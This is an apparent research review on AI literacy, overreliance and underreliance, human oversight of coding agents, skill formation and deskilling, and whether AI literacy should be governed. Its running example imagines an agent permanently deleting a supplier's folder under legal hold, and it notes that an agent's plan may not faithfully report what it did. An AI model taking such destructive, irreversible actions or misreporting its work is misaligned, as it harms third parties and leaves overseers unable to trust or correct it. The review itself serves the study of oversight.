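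An invented example shows why both rates are needed. A bookkeeper asks a chatbot 100 questions, and it answers 80 correctly. At first she accepts 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. After a lesson full of examples of chatbots' mistakes, she accepts 75% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Both before and after the lesson, she corrects half of the wrong answers she rejects and replaces every right answer she rejects with a wrong one.

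| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 10 |
| Wrong answers rejected and corrected | 3 | 5 |
| Correct in the end (of 100) | 75 | 65 |
| Overreliance | 70% | 50% |
| Underreliance | 10% | 25% |

After the lesson, the bookkeeper gets ten fewer answers right, and she would have got 80 right by accepting everything. She is more suspicious but no better at spotting mistakes, and her d′, the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory, falls from about 0.76 to 0.67. A researcher who measured only overreliance would miss this and call the lesson a success.

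General suspicion is therefore not the same as literacy, although it sometimes helps. With these rates, the lesson would raise her accuracy if the chatbot were right less than 40% of the time. It could also be worthwhile if some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose the 100 answers were instead an agent's proposed deletions, 20 of them harmful. After the lesson she would approve four fewer harmful deletions and refuse twelve more harmless ones, which is worthwhile if a harmful deletion is more than three times as bad as a needless refusal. That is probably the case for an office manager with records under legal hold. But she doesn't need a course on AI to refuse more often, because a simple rule to say no when in doubt would be enough.

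### Doctors with twenty hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

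The doctors with unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, they were right on only about 62% of the cases with altered ones. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of doctors in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

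These results do not show that the training failed, because Qazi and colleagues varied the advice and every doctor in the trial had taken the course. In the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, Akhtar et al. (2025) planned to interpret a larger gap between the groups as stronger automation bias, but without untrained doctors for comparison, there is no way to tell whether 14 points is large. Untrained doctors might have lost 25 points, or the same 14. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* does not provide that comparison either, because all 60 doctors in that trial had also been trained.

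The 14 points also combine two effects. Doctors who saw an altered recommendation received a wrong suggestion and also lacked the correct one their colleagues had. The trial would have needed a group working without AI to separate these effects. The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had such a group, and participants did far worse with wrong advice than with none. Something similar probably happened to some of the doctors.

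The trial shows that people can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training, which is far more than most employers would pay for. A hospital should not rely on a course as its only safeguard.

### Short lessons

Researchers were studying AI literacy lessons before ChatGPT came out. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) examined how teaching people about machine learning affects their use of its predictions. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reported that, in earlier research, literacy lessons had worked only for people with certain characteristics. It also noted that some other remedies, including the friction designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

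Some early results were more encouraging. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute reading reduced both overreliance and underreliance. In a 2021 experiment, Chiang and Yin warned people that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data, and overreliance fell. Participants learned which cases to doubt, which is more useful than hearing only that AI makes mistakes.

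Puppart and Aru tested Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly assigned each student to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of real errors. On average, students spent 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the shorter one. Both groups then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were right and four were plausible but wrong.

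Students who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right ones, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Because half of the recommendations were right, these rates imply that the control group made the correct choice about 62% of the time and the students with the lesson about 57%, which resembles the bookkeeper's result.

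Students who rejected a wrong recommendation usually didn't find the right answer. They solved the puzzle 22 of the 69 times they did this, or about a third, which is less than the half assumed for the bookkeeper. Across all eight puzzles, students got 43% right, but they would have got 50% by accepting everything ChatGPT recommended. The study's design partly explains the lower score, because students couldn't choose an answer after rejecting it, so anyone who rejected a right recommendation was bound to get the puzzle wrong.

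The experiment had only 36 students, so its results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in overreliance to a 13-point rise. Puppart and Aru suggest that even a larger study would probably not find a large benefit, but their data can't support that. They also excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson, which probably makes the lesson look more effective than it would be in a classroom where some pupils skim.

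Puppart and Aru offer two explanations for the lack of benefit. The text may have taught too little about ChatGPT's limits, since students who read it did not report knowing significantly more about them than the control group. Or AI literacy may not affect overreliance directly. Students who read the text did not think for longer before deciding, and students who took longer over wrong recommendations were less likely to accept them. But students who took longer over correct recommendations were more likely to reject them, so slowing people down, like making them suspicious, may lead them to reject good advice too.

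The students' extra rejections seem to reflect a general aversion to AI after seeing it fail. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because an aversion should also have reduced overreliance. But overreliance did fall slightly, and the sample was too small to rule out a real reduction. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons also teach what chatbots are good at. This seems right whatever explains the rejections, since people who know only about chatbots' failures have no reason to accept their answers.

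### Warnings and changed beliefs

Warnings are easier to give than lessons, but the evidence on them is mixed. Puppart and Aru cite a 2024 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which reminders to verify a language model's output reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), however, cites a randomised trial in the journal *Medical Education* in which, according to its title, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. The results may differ because a reminder to verify tells users what to do, while the other warning only tells them that mistakes are possible.

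Changing what people believe about AI doesn't reliably change what they do with its answers either. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. People who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. The researchers found the same effect on beliefs in a follow-up with 604 people, but they describe the effects on reliance only as "nuanced".

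*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) has a more encouraging result on a related question, whether AI literacy helps people resist persuasion. Some participants saw a general warning before a conversation in which a language model tried to change their views, and others saw none. In one study, a third group also learned the model's goal in their conversation. According to the title, the warning helped. This doesn't show that people relied on AI more wisely, though. Resisting persuasion can mean ignoring sound arguments as well as misleading ones, so the warning may have made people more suspicious without improving their judgement.

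### A workshop with practice

People may need to practise checking AI output, not only read about its faults. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French school with pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

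Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Without telling the pupils, the researchers had left important information out of half the prompts, which made poor answers likely.

Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the weak prompts, while the others accepted 66.7%. For good prompts, the rates were much closer, at 74.4% and 79.2%. This is roughly the pattern that literacy should produce, with pupils becoming more doubtful mainly of weak prompts. But the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. Pupils from the workshop also had a higher d′, 0.53 against 0.28, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

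The workshop's clearest effect was on follow-up questions. After accepting a weak prompt, pupils who had attended asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Asking a follow-up question fits neither overreliance nor underreliance, because the pupil has neither accepted nor rejected the answer. An office manager does something similar when she asks an agent what it checked before it called a folder unused.

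The workshop may also have reduced the harm of rejecting good suggestions. When pupils in the control group replaced a good prompt with their own, they scored about 4 points lower out of 20 than when they used it. Pupils who had taken the workshop scored no lower when they replaced one. This matters because the bookkeeper's lesson did harm only if we assume that she loses the right answers she rejects. If she could work out more than five in six of them herself, the lesson would leave her better off, even if she got no better at spotting the chatbot's mistakes.

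The benefit to the pupils' final work was modest, with average scores of 11.4 out of 20 after the workshop and 10.3 without it. The comparison is also weaker than in a randomised trial because Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were weaker or less interested than their classmates, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was. A test after two days also cannot show whether the habits last.

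The difference between practising and reading may not explain why the two studies had different results. The French pupils practised for part of two hours, while the Estonian students read for four minutes. The studies also differed in the participants' age, the task and the way the researchers formed the groups. To separate the effect of practice from that of time, an experiment would need to give one group two hours of reading and another two hours of exercises.

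Other research suggests which habits such exercises could teach. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a 2026 experiment in which 77 people did quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a language model that the researchers had supplied with plausible misinformation. The people who relied on the model least read the task carefully first and looked closely at particular passages. Those who relied on it most skipped that first reading, copied whole paragraphs and accepted misinformation even when they hesitated. Their hesitation suggests that some people notice something wrong but don't act on it. Clerc and colleagues think their workshop may have helped mainly with this problem, by linking pupils' doubts to something they could do about them.

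### People who already know more about AI

Other studies compare people who already differ in what they know about AI. Unlike short experiments, these studies can cover years of experience, but they can't show that the knowledge caused the difference in behaviour. People who learn about AI may already be more careful, better educated or more interested in computers.

Puppart and Aru cite two studies in support of AI literacy. Horowitz and Kahn found in 2023 that people with more background knowledge of AI tended to show less overreliance and less underreliance. Jacobs and colleagues found in a 2021 study of antidepressant prescriptions that clinicians who described themselves as "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar". The second result is hard to interpret because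 agreeing with a recommendation is overreliance only if the recommendation is wrong. The clinicians who knew machine learning may have avoided bad advice, ignored good advice, or both.

AI literacy has a different relationship with willingness to use AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy tend to be more receptive to AI, so teaching people about AI could lead them to use it less. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) starts from the more hopeful theory that literacy redirects students' use of AI towards checking and evaluating, rather than reducing it. Both could be true of different people. But willingness to use AI doesn't measure reliance, since keen users may check its answers more carefully than reluctant ones do.

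More knowledge of AI may also bring misplaced confidence. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser* (Fernandes et al., 2024) found that people who solved reasoning problems with AI overestimated their performance, and that those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. This complicates the case for literacy, because people who are sure they did well have little reason to check their answers. However, it doesn't show that literate people accept more wrong answers, since someone can misjudge their total score and still judge sensibly which answers to accept.

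Knowing the subject involves a similar trade-off, because experts have more reason to trust their own judgement but sometimes trust it too much. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI showed only a label, and that label was correct, the tutors were still wrong about 21% of the time and the online workers about 13%. When the AI also explained its reasoning in words, there was no significant difference between the groups, so experts may accept good advice if they can see the reasons for it.

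Anthropic's AI Fluency Index (2026) counts behaviours visible in people's conversations with Claude, such as refining a request or questioning the model's reasoning. Users were less likely to question the reasoning when Claude produced something finished, such as a document or code. That fits the fear that polished work discourages checking, but some of those users may have tested the code or read the document after the conversation ended. The index also doesn't record whether Claude's answers were right, so it can't be used to measure overreliance or underreliance.

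### What literacy scales measure

A study that links AI literacy to reliance depends on measuring literacy accurately, and many AI literacy scales ask people to rate themselves. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment on resisting persuasion, used a shortened version of a common questionnaire, the Meta AI Literacy Scale. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7 with statements such as "I can prevent AI from influencing me in my everyday decisions." Someone who is influenced by AI without noticing it would sincerely agree with that statement.

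The pupils in Clerc and colleagues' study also filled in questionnaires about generative AI and about how they monitor their own thinking. Their scores on both were almost uncorrelated with how well they did on the science problems (0.01 and 0.04), and didn't predict how they handled the chatbot. The Estonian students who read the lesson on ChatGPT said they had learned more about using it wisely than the control group did, but they made slightly worse choices about when to accept its answers.

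Results like these may be due to poor questionnaires, and so may be little evidence about literacy itself. Suppose that true AI literacy correlates at 0.5 with wise reliance, a strong relationship, and that a questionnaire correlates at only 0.3 with true literacy. If the errors are unrelated, the questionnaire should correlate at about 0.15 with reliance (0.5 × 0.3). In a sample of 116 pupils, a correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be statistically significant, so a researcher would probably find no significant link even though literacy was important. Even 0.3 may be too high, given how weakly people's self-ratings matched their test scores in the studies that Verí pooled.

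The same reasoning applies to positive findings. If people who call themselves AI-literate rely on AI more wisely, the cause might be their confidence, education or interest in the subject. Clinicians who say they are extremely familiar with machine learning may also prefer to reach their own conclusions.

Tests with right and wrong answers avoid this problem, but researchers often keep them very short. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on how to communicate the risks of health advice from language models, used two items from an established test, scored from 0 to 2, and told participants not to look anything up. With only three possible scores, it is hard to distinguish a careful user from a lucky guesser, and two items can't cover much of what a person needs to know.

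In a 2024 systematic review of AI literacy scales, which Nama cites, Lintner found that nobody had tested any of them across cultures. The same questions may therefore measure different things in France and Pakistan, so scores from the two countries cannot safely be compared.

Clerc and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge literacy lessons by what people do as well as by what they say about themselves. This is sound advice, but if literacy simply means behaving well with AI, the claim that literacy leads to wise reliance becomes true by definition. Researchers need to test knowledge and measure behaviour separately to find out whether knowledge improves behaviour.

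### From single answers to agents

The Pakistani doctors, the Estonian students and the French pupils all judged answers from a chatbot, and none of them supervised an agent. Their results may not apply to agents, because an agent's user often cannot see a mistake in time or undo it, as Nama points out. Lessons about false facts and invented references also don't cover permissions, which an agent's user has to decide on first.

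The measures of overreliance and underreliance carry over easily to permission prompts, where they are the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Ghosh and colleagues applied them to an AI system's plans and drafts, counting unnecessary corrections to error-free work as underreliance. But they tested friction and did not teach participants about AI beforehand.

A trial of AI literacy training could build on this work by randomly assigning office workers to a course on supervising agents, a course of equal length on something else, or no course. Some weeks later, everyone would supervise the same agent, which would propose a few harmful actions among many harmless ones. The researchers would record how often people approved each kind. They would also record which permissions people granted at the start, since a worker who never lets the agent delete anything will have fewer harmful requests to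 catch. A fourth group, given no course but a better-designed approval prompt, would show whether the money is better spent on improving the product than on training.

Such a trial should also let people say they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit they did not know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they stood to gain from being accurate. The AI in that experiment was almost always wrong, so the effect may differ with a more reliable system. The researchers name AI literacy training as one possible remedy, still to be tested. Learning to admit uncertainty may be the most valuable thing a course could teach the office manager who has forgotten the memo about the legal hold.

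## Do people stay active as they gain experience with agents?

A course on AI lasts a few hours, but an office manager who uses an agent every day keeps learning from the experience for months. She may learn which requests need a close look, but she may also stop checking because nothing usually goes wrong.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while the figure was over 40% among people with about 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work an agent does between one user message and the next) compared with 5%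 for new users.

Anthropic's explanation is that users change their oversight strategy, and part of this explanation appears in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users approve each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. They have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, and on this reading they have become skilled monitors.

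The same figures are also consistent with users paying less attention. Users may switch off approval prompts because they are tired of them, and then watch less closely than they think. The rise in interruptions is weak evidence against this, because switching off prompts would tend to increase interruptions anyway. Without prompts, a user who dislikes a command can't refuse it in advance and has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals, so the two percentages don't show whether people step in more or less often overall.

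People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Some interruptions had little to do with oversight. Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17% of cases, and users had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they correct the agent or add context in about 3% of turns.

The interruption rate alone cannot show how well someone monitors an agent. In an invented example, two users each watch 100 turns, and the agent makes a serious mistake in ten of them. The first user stops eight of the bad turns and one good one. The second stops one bad turn and eight good ones, mostly out of impatience. Both interrupt 9% of turns, but only the first monitors the agent well.

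To tell the readings apart, Anthropic would need an independent record of which turns contained a serious mistake. It could then compare how many of those turns, and how many harmless ones, new and experienced users stopped. The timing of interruptions would also help, since a person who is watching should interrupt soon after the agent goes wrong and before the damage is done. It would also be useful to know when people choose automatic approval, because a programmer who uses it for a throwaway prototype but turns it off for a live database is still exercising judgement.

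Anthropic would also have to follow the same people over time, because those who reach 750 sessions may have been confident from the start, and people who had a bad experience may have left. The interruption figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so even the most experienced had used the product for only about five months. Five months is long enough to form a habit, but probably too short to show how years of delegation affect a person's skills.

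Other figures from the same analysis are somewhat concerning. Among developers using Claude through Anthropic's public programming interface, 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks involve more actions, so approving each one is less practical. The very longest turns in Claude Code also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The median turn is still only about 45 seconds, but 45 minutes is longer than people could keep watching a quiet display in the experiments Bainbridge cited.

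### Which decisions people keep

People can stay active by deciding what the agent should do, even if they don't watch it work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

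This fits the earlier finding that Claude Code users reject plans far more readily than commands. But the most dangerous choices can arise when a plan is carried out. For example, once the office manager decides to free up space in the mailbox, the agent chooses which folders to delete. In these sessions, each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100.

Anthropic also had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the task seems to bring most of the benefit. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, while everyone else abandoned 5–7%.

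In Anthropic's study, expertise means domain knowledge, not AI literacy. For example, an experienced engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert if she can tell Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and notices when it gets one wrong. The study compares different sessions rather than following people as they learn, so it can't show that using an agent turns novices into experts.

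Some of the link between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic measured them. Claude rated users' expertise partly by what they asked it to verify, and a session counted as a verified success if it appeared successful and left firm evidence, such as passed tests. A user who asks for tests could therefore get a higher expertise rating and produce the evidence of success. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that matched in subject, type of work and value, from people in similar occupations. This makes it less likely that the link exists because experts chose easier tasks, but it doesn't remove the overlap between the two measures.

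Success is also not the same as oversight. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people left most hidden defects in place when the code passed its checks, and many of those sessions could have counted as successes here. A user's explicit confirmation also counts as evidence of success, so if the office manager thanks the agent for clearing the mailbox, her thanks would count even though the supplier's folder is gone.

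Abandonment is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic counts a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code, and sees novices' higher rate as a sign that they struggle to steer the agent. That is probably right for most programming tasks, but if an agent is deleting the wrong mail, giving up early may be the user's best choice.

Experts also gave the agent more to do. A typical message from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. The people best able to notice mistakes therefore have more to check after each instruction.

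### What experienced developers say they do

Interviews can show some of what usage records leave out. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Nearly all used agents several times a week for their jobs, and 12 used them daily.

The developers oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it run, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning as it worked. Several noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One had found that correcting an agent halfway through did not get it back on track, so this developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

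These accounts fit neither reading of Anthropic's figures very well. Many of the developers worked hard before and after the agent ran, though they were not vigilant monitors. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another read and approved every line of code. Others left the settings alone, or let agents run freely on prototypes that nobody would depend on.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that people skipped live monitoring because they had split the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. This can be sensible for code, since a developer can throw away a bad change before anyone uses it. It would work poorly for the office manager if the agent deletes mail permanently. Reviewing the result wouldn't recover the mail, so she would have to rely on the limits she had set beforehand.

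Reviewing was hard even for these developers. They found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, and each time they asked for a correction they had to check everything again in case the agent had changed something else. They coped by taking four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One developer looked at the plan and the result but ignored everything in between.
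- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that, with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code at all.
- They skimmed summaries, explanations and the names of functions for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they were out of their depth. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

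Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although both could make the same mistake.

The researchers at first disagreed about whether these habits were risky shortcuts or ways of coping. They concluded that the habits were imperfect but necessary, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That is reasonable, but some shortcuts are safer than others. Developers can compare a plan with the finished work or improve a weak set of tests, but those who don't know the programming language have much less basis for judging the code, and reading every line may only make them feel that they have checked it.

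The interviews are limited evidence because 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, all of them described their own habits, and nobody counted the mistakes they missed. Mitchell and colleagues, including Passi, cite the study as evidence that people's ability to oversee declines. It does show experienced people taking shortcuts, but the researchers interviewed each developer only once and had no beginners to compare them with, so they couldn't show that anyone's oversight had got worse.

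### Whether people learn enough to supervise

Mitchell and colleagues' claim that oversight degrades the overseer covers two problems. People who delegate a task from the start may never learn to do it well, and people who already do it well may lose the skill. The experimental evidence is stronger for the first problem.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library (a package of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. The assistant was a chatbot that could see their code and write complete solutions. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

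The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, perhaps because those without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The debugging gap matters for oversight because much of supervising a programming agent is finding out why code is wrong.

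How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four programmers who had it write all the code finished fastest but scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Two who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions about it until they understood it scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

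Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more than chatbots do, because agents require less thought from the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by having 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Nobody told the students that they would later have to answer questions about their code and extend it without the agent.

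The students with the agent built more accurate websites in less time, but they understood their own code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They did only slightly better when extending that code, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the better websites they started from. The agent seems to have given students good code but left them less able to work with it.

The six students who let the agent's changes through by typing the next prompt answered 62% of the comprehension questions correctly, while the seven who accepted changes file by file answered 78%. Both groups were small, and the second group already knew more about web programming. Even that group scored below the chatbot group's average, so reviewing an agent's work may not teach people as much as doing the work.

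Prior knowledge predicted how well students in both groups understood their code, but among students with the agent, it did not predict the quality of their first website. A teacher or manager who looked only at the finished product could not have told which students understood it. Measures of success such as Anthropic's have the same weakness.

Balepur and colleagues tested students immediately after one small project. Their experiment showed that the students had understood less, but it didn't show that they had lost knowledge they already had. Many would have learned more about the code if they had worked on it longer.

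Other trials show that AI can help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people under supervision. Access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. But the paper also describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without AI by about 0.42 standard deviations.

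In both cases, the outcome depended on what people asked for. Contractor and Reyes found gains mainly among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. In the larger set of trials, the harm was mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. People again chose how to use the AI, so existing differences between them may partly explain these results.

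People don't necessarily develop good habits as they gain experience. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought learning with AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. Two of them guarded against this by insisting on understanding the code they used. One had been a junior developer for a year, and the other for only four months.

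### Whether people lose skills they already have

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues used past records from four Polish centres to measure how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

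The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. If AI caused the fall, doctors who had come to rely on it missed growths they would previously have found. But this was a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomised one, so the rate may have fallen because fewer of the later patients had growths to find. The researchers adjusted for some differences but could not rule out explanations like this.

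A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations and recorded how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
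|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their unaided performance did not differ significantly before and after they used it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly at any stage.

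The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues point out that Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Skill may decline while people use AI and recover afterwards. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have lost any skill, since AI did not improve their detection rate and they may not have relied on it. The Norwegian study could not separate these explanations because nobody tested the doctors without AI during the middle phase.

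The Norwegian study was also too small to rule out a meaningful decline. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors each performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Doctors may also have improved with ordinary practice during the study, which would hide some loss.

Two other studies offer weak evidence against skill loss. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, but the doctors were also gaining experience over those three years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, based on past records of only six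 doctors.

Agents could probably erode people's skills more than AI does in colonoscopy. A doctor using AI still steers the camera and looks at the bowel, so she keeps practising much of the task. An office manager whose agent sorts all the mail may stop reading it, and within a year she may no longer know which suppliers matter. But she could relearn that from the files or a colleague, whereas learning to spot a small growth on a moving image takes long practice.

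These studies also measured how well people did the task themselves, rather than how well they supervised a system doing it. Mitchell and colleagues rely on similar evidence, including a study in which people who wrote essays with AI showed weaker brain connectivity. That may reflect less effort, but it does not show that those people would approve a harmful deletion.

Bainbridge and Mitchell and colleagues both recommend regular spells of manual work, which could protect skill if it does recover once people work without AI. But the Norwegian doctors spent months without AI in the last phase, so their results can't show whether sorting one week's mail by hand every few months would be enough for the office manager.

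## Should users' AI literacy be a matter of governance?

Courses, practice and periods of manual work cost money, and users and their employers still mostly decide whether to pay for them. Treating AI literacy as a matter of governance means no longer leaving that decision entirely to them. A government could require employers to train staff who supervise agents, require vendors to explain what their agents can do, add AI literacy to the school curriculum, or even license users as it licenses drivers. Each measure puts the burden on different people, so an argument for one may not support another.

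### Arguments for treating literacy as governance

An agent's mistakes often harm people who never chose to use it. If the office manager lets an agent delete the supplier's folder, the supplier may lose evidence it needs in court, and it could not have prevented this by learning more about AI. Societies often require some competence from people whose activities endanger others, which is why drivers need licences. If supervising an agent similarly endangers others, the people who do it should also have to meet a minimum standard of competence.

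The comparison with driving is the weakest part of this argument. Users control much less of what an agent does than drivers control of what a car does. Examiners also know how to test driving, but nobody has yet validated a full test of whether someone can supervise an agent. The supplier also has no reason to care how the company keeps the folder safe. Making the company pay for lost evidence might protect the supplier just as well, and the company could then choose between training the manager and removing the agent's delete command.

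Nama is more concerned with who benefits and who is harmed. Organisations save money when they deploy agents without preparing anyone to supervise them, while users, patients and customers bear much of the harm. Organisations that don't bear the harm tend to spend too little on preventing it, so deployers will prepare people too little unless somebody makes them do more. Nama builds on Petrozzino, who used "ethical debt" for the consequences of deploying AI systems without first looking for ethical problems. She observed that developers and deployers create this debt, but the burden falls on marginalised communities.

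Suppose, with invented figures, that training a department costs $20,000 and prevents $50,000 of expected harm, of which only $10,000 would have fallen on the company. Training would leave the company $10,000 worse off, so it has no financial reason to provide it, even though society as a whole would be $30,000 better off. A rule requiring the training would solve this. But if the training prevented only $15,000 of harm, the rule would waste $5,000, and there is little evidence that short courses prevent harm. The argument therefore supports making deployers pay for the harm more than it supports making them run courses.

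Labour economists have long argued that employers have less reason to fund training in skills that are useful to many employers, because they bear the full cost and workers who leave take the skills with them, perhaps to a competitor. Vendors have a similar problem, since teaching people to limit any agent's access also helps rivals' customers and may make people warier of the vendor's own product. If employers and vendors would therefore rather teach people how to use one product, schools or public funds will have to provide much of the general teaching.

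Workers could instead pay for general training themselves, since it should help them earn more. But this works only if the next employer can recognise the skill, which is difficult without a trustworthy test. An employer whose staff stay for ten years has good reason to train them, so the shortfall probably varies widely between firms.

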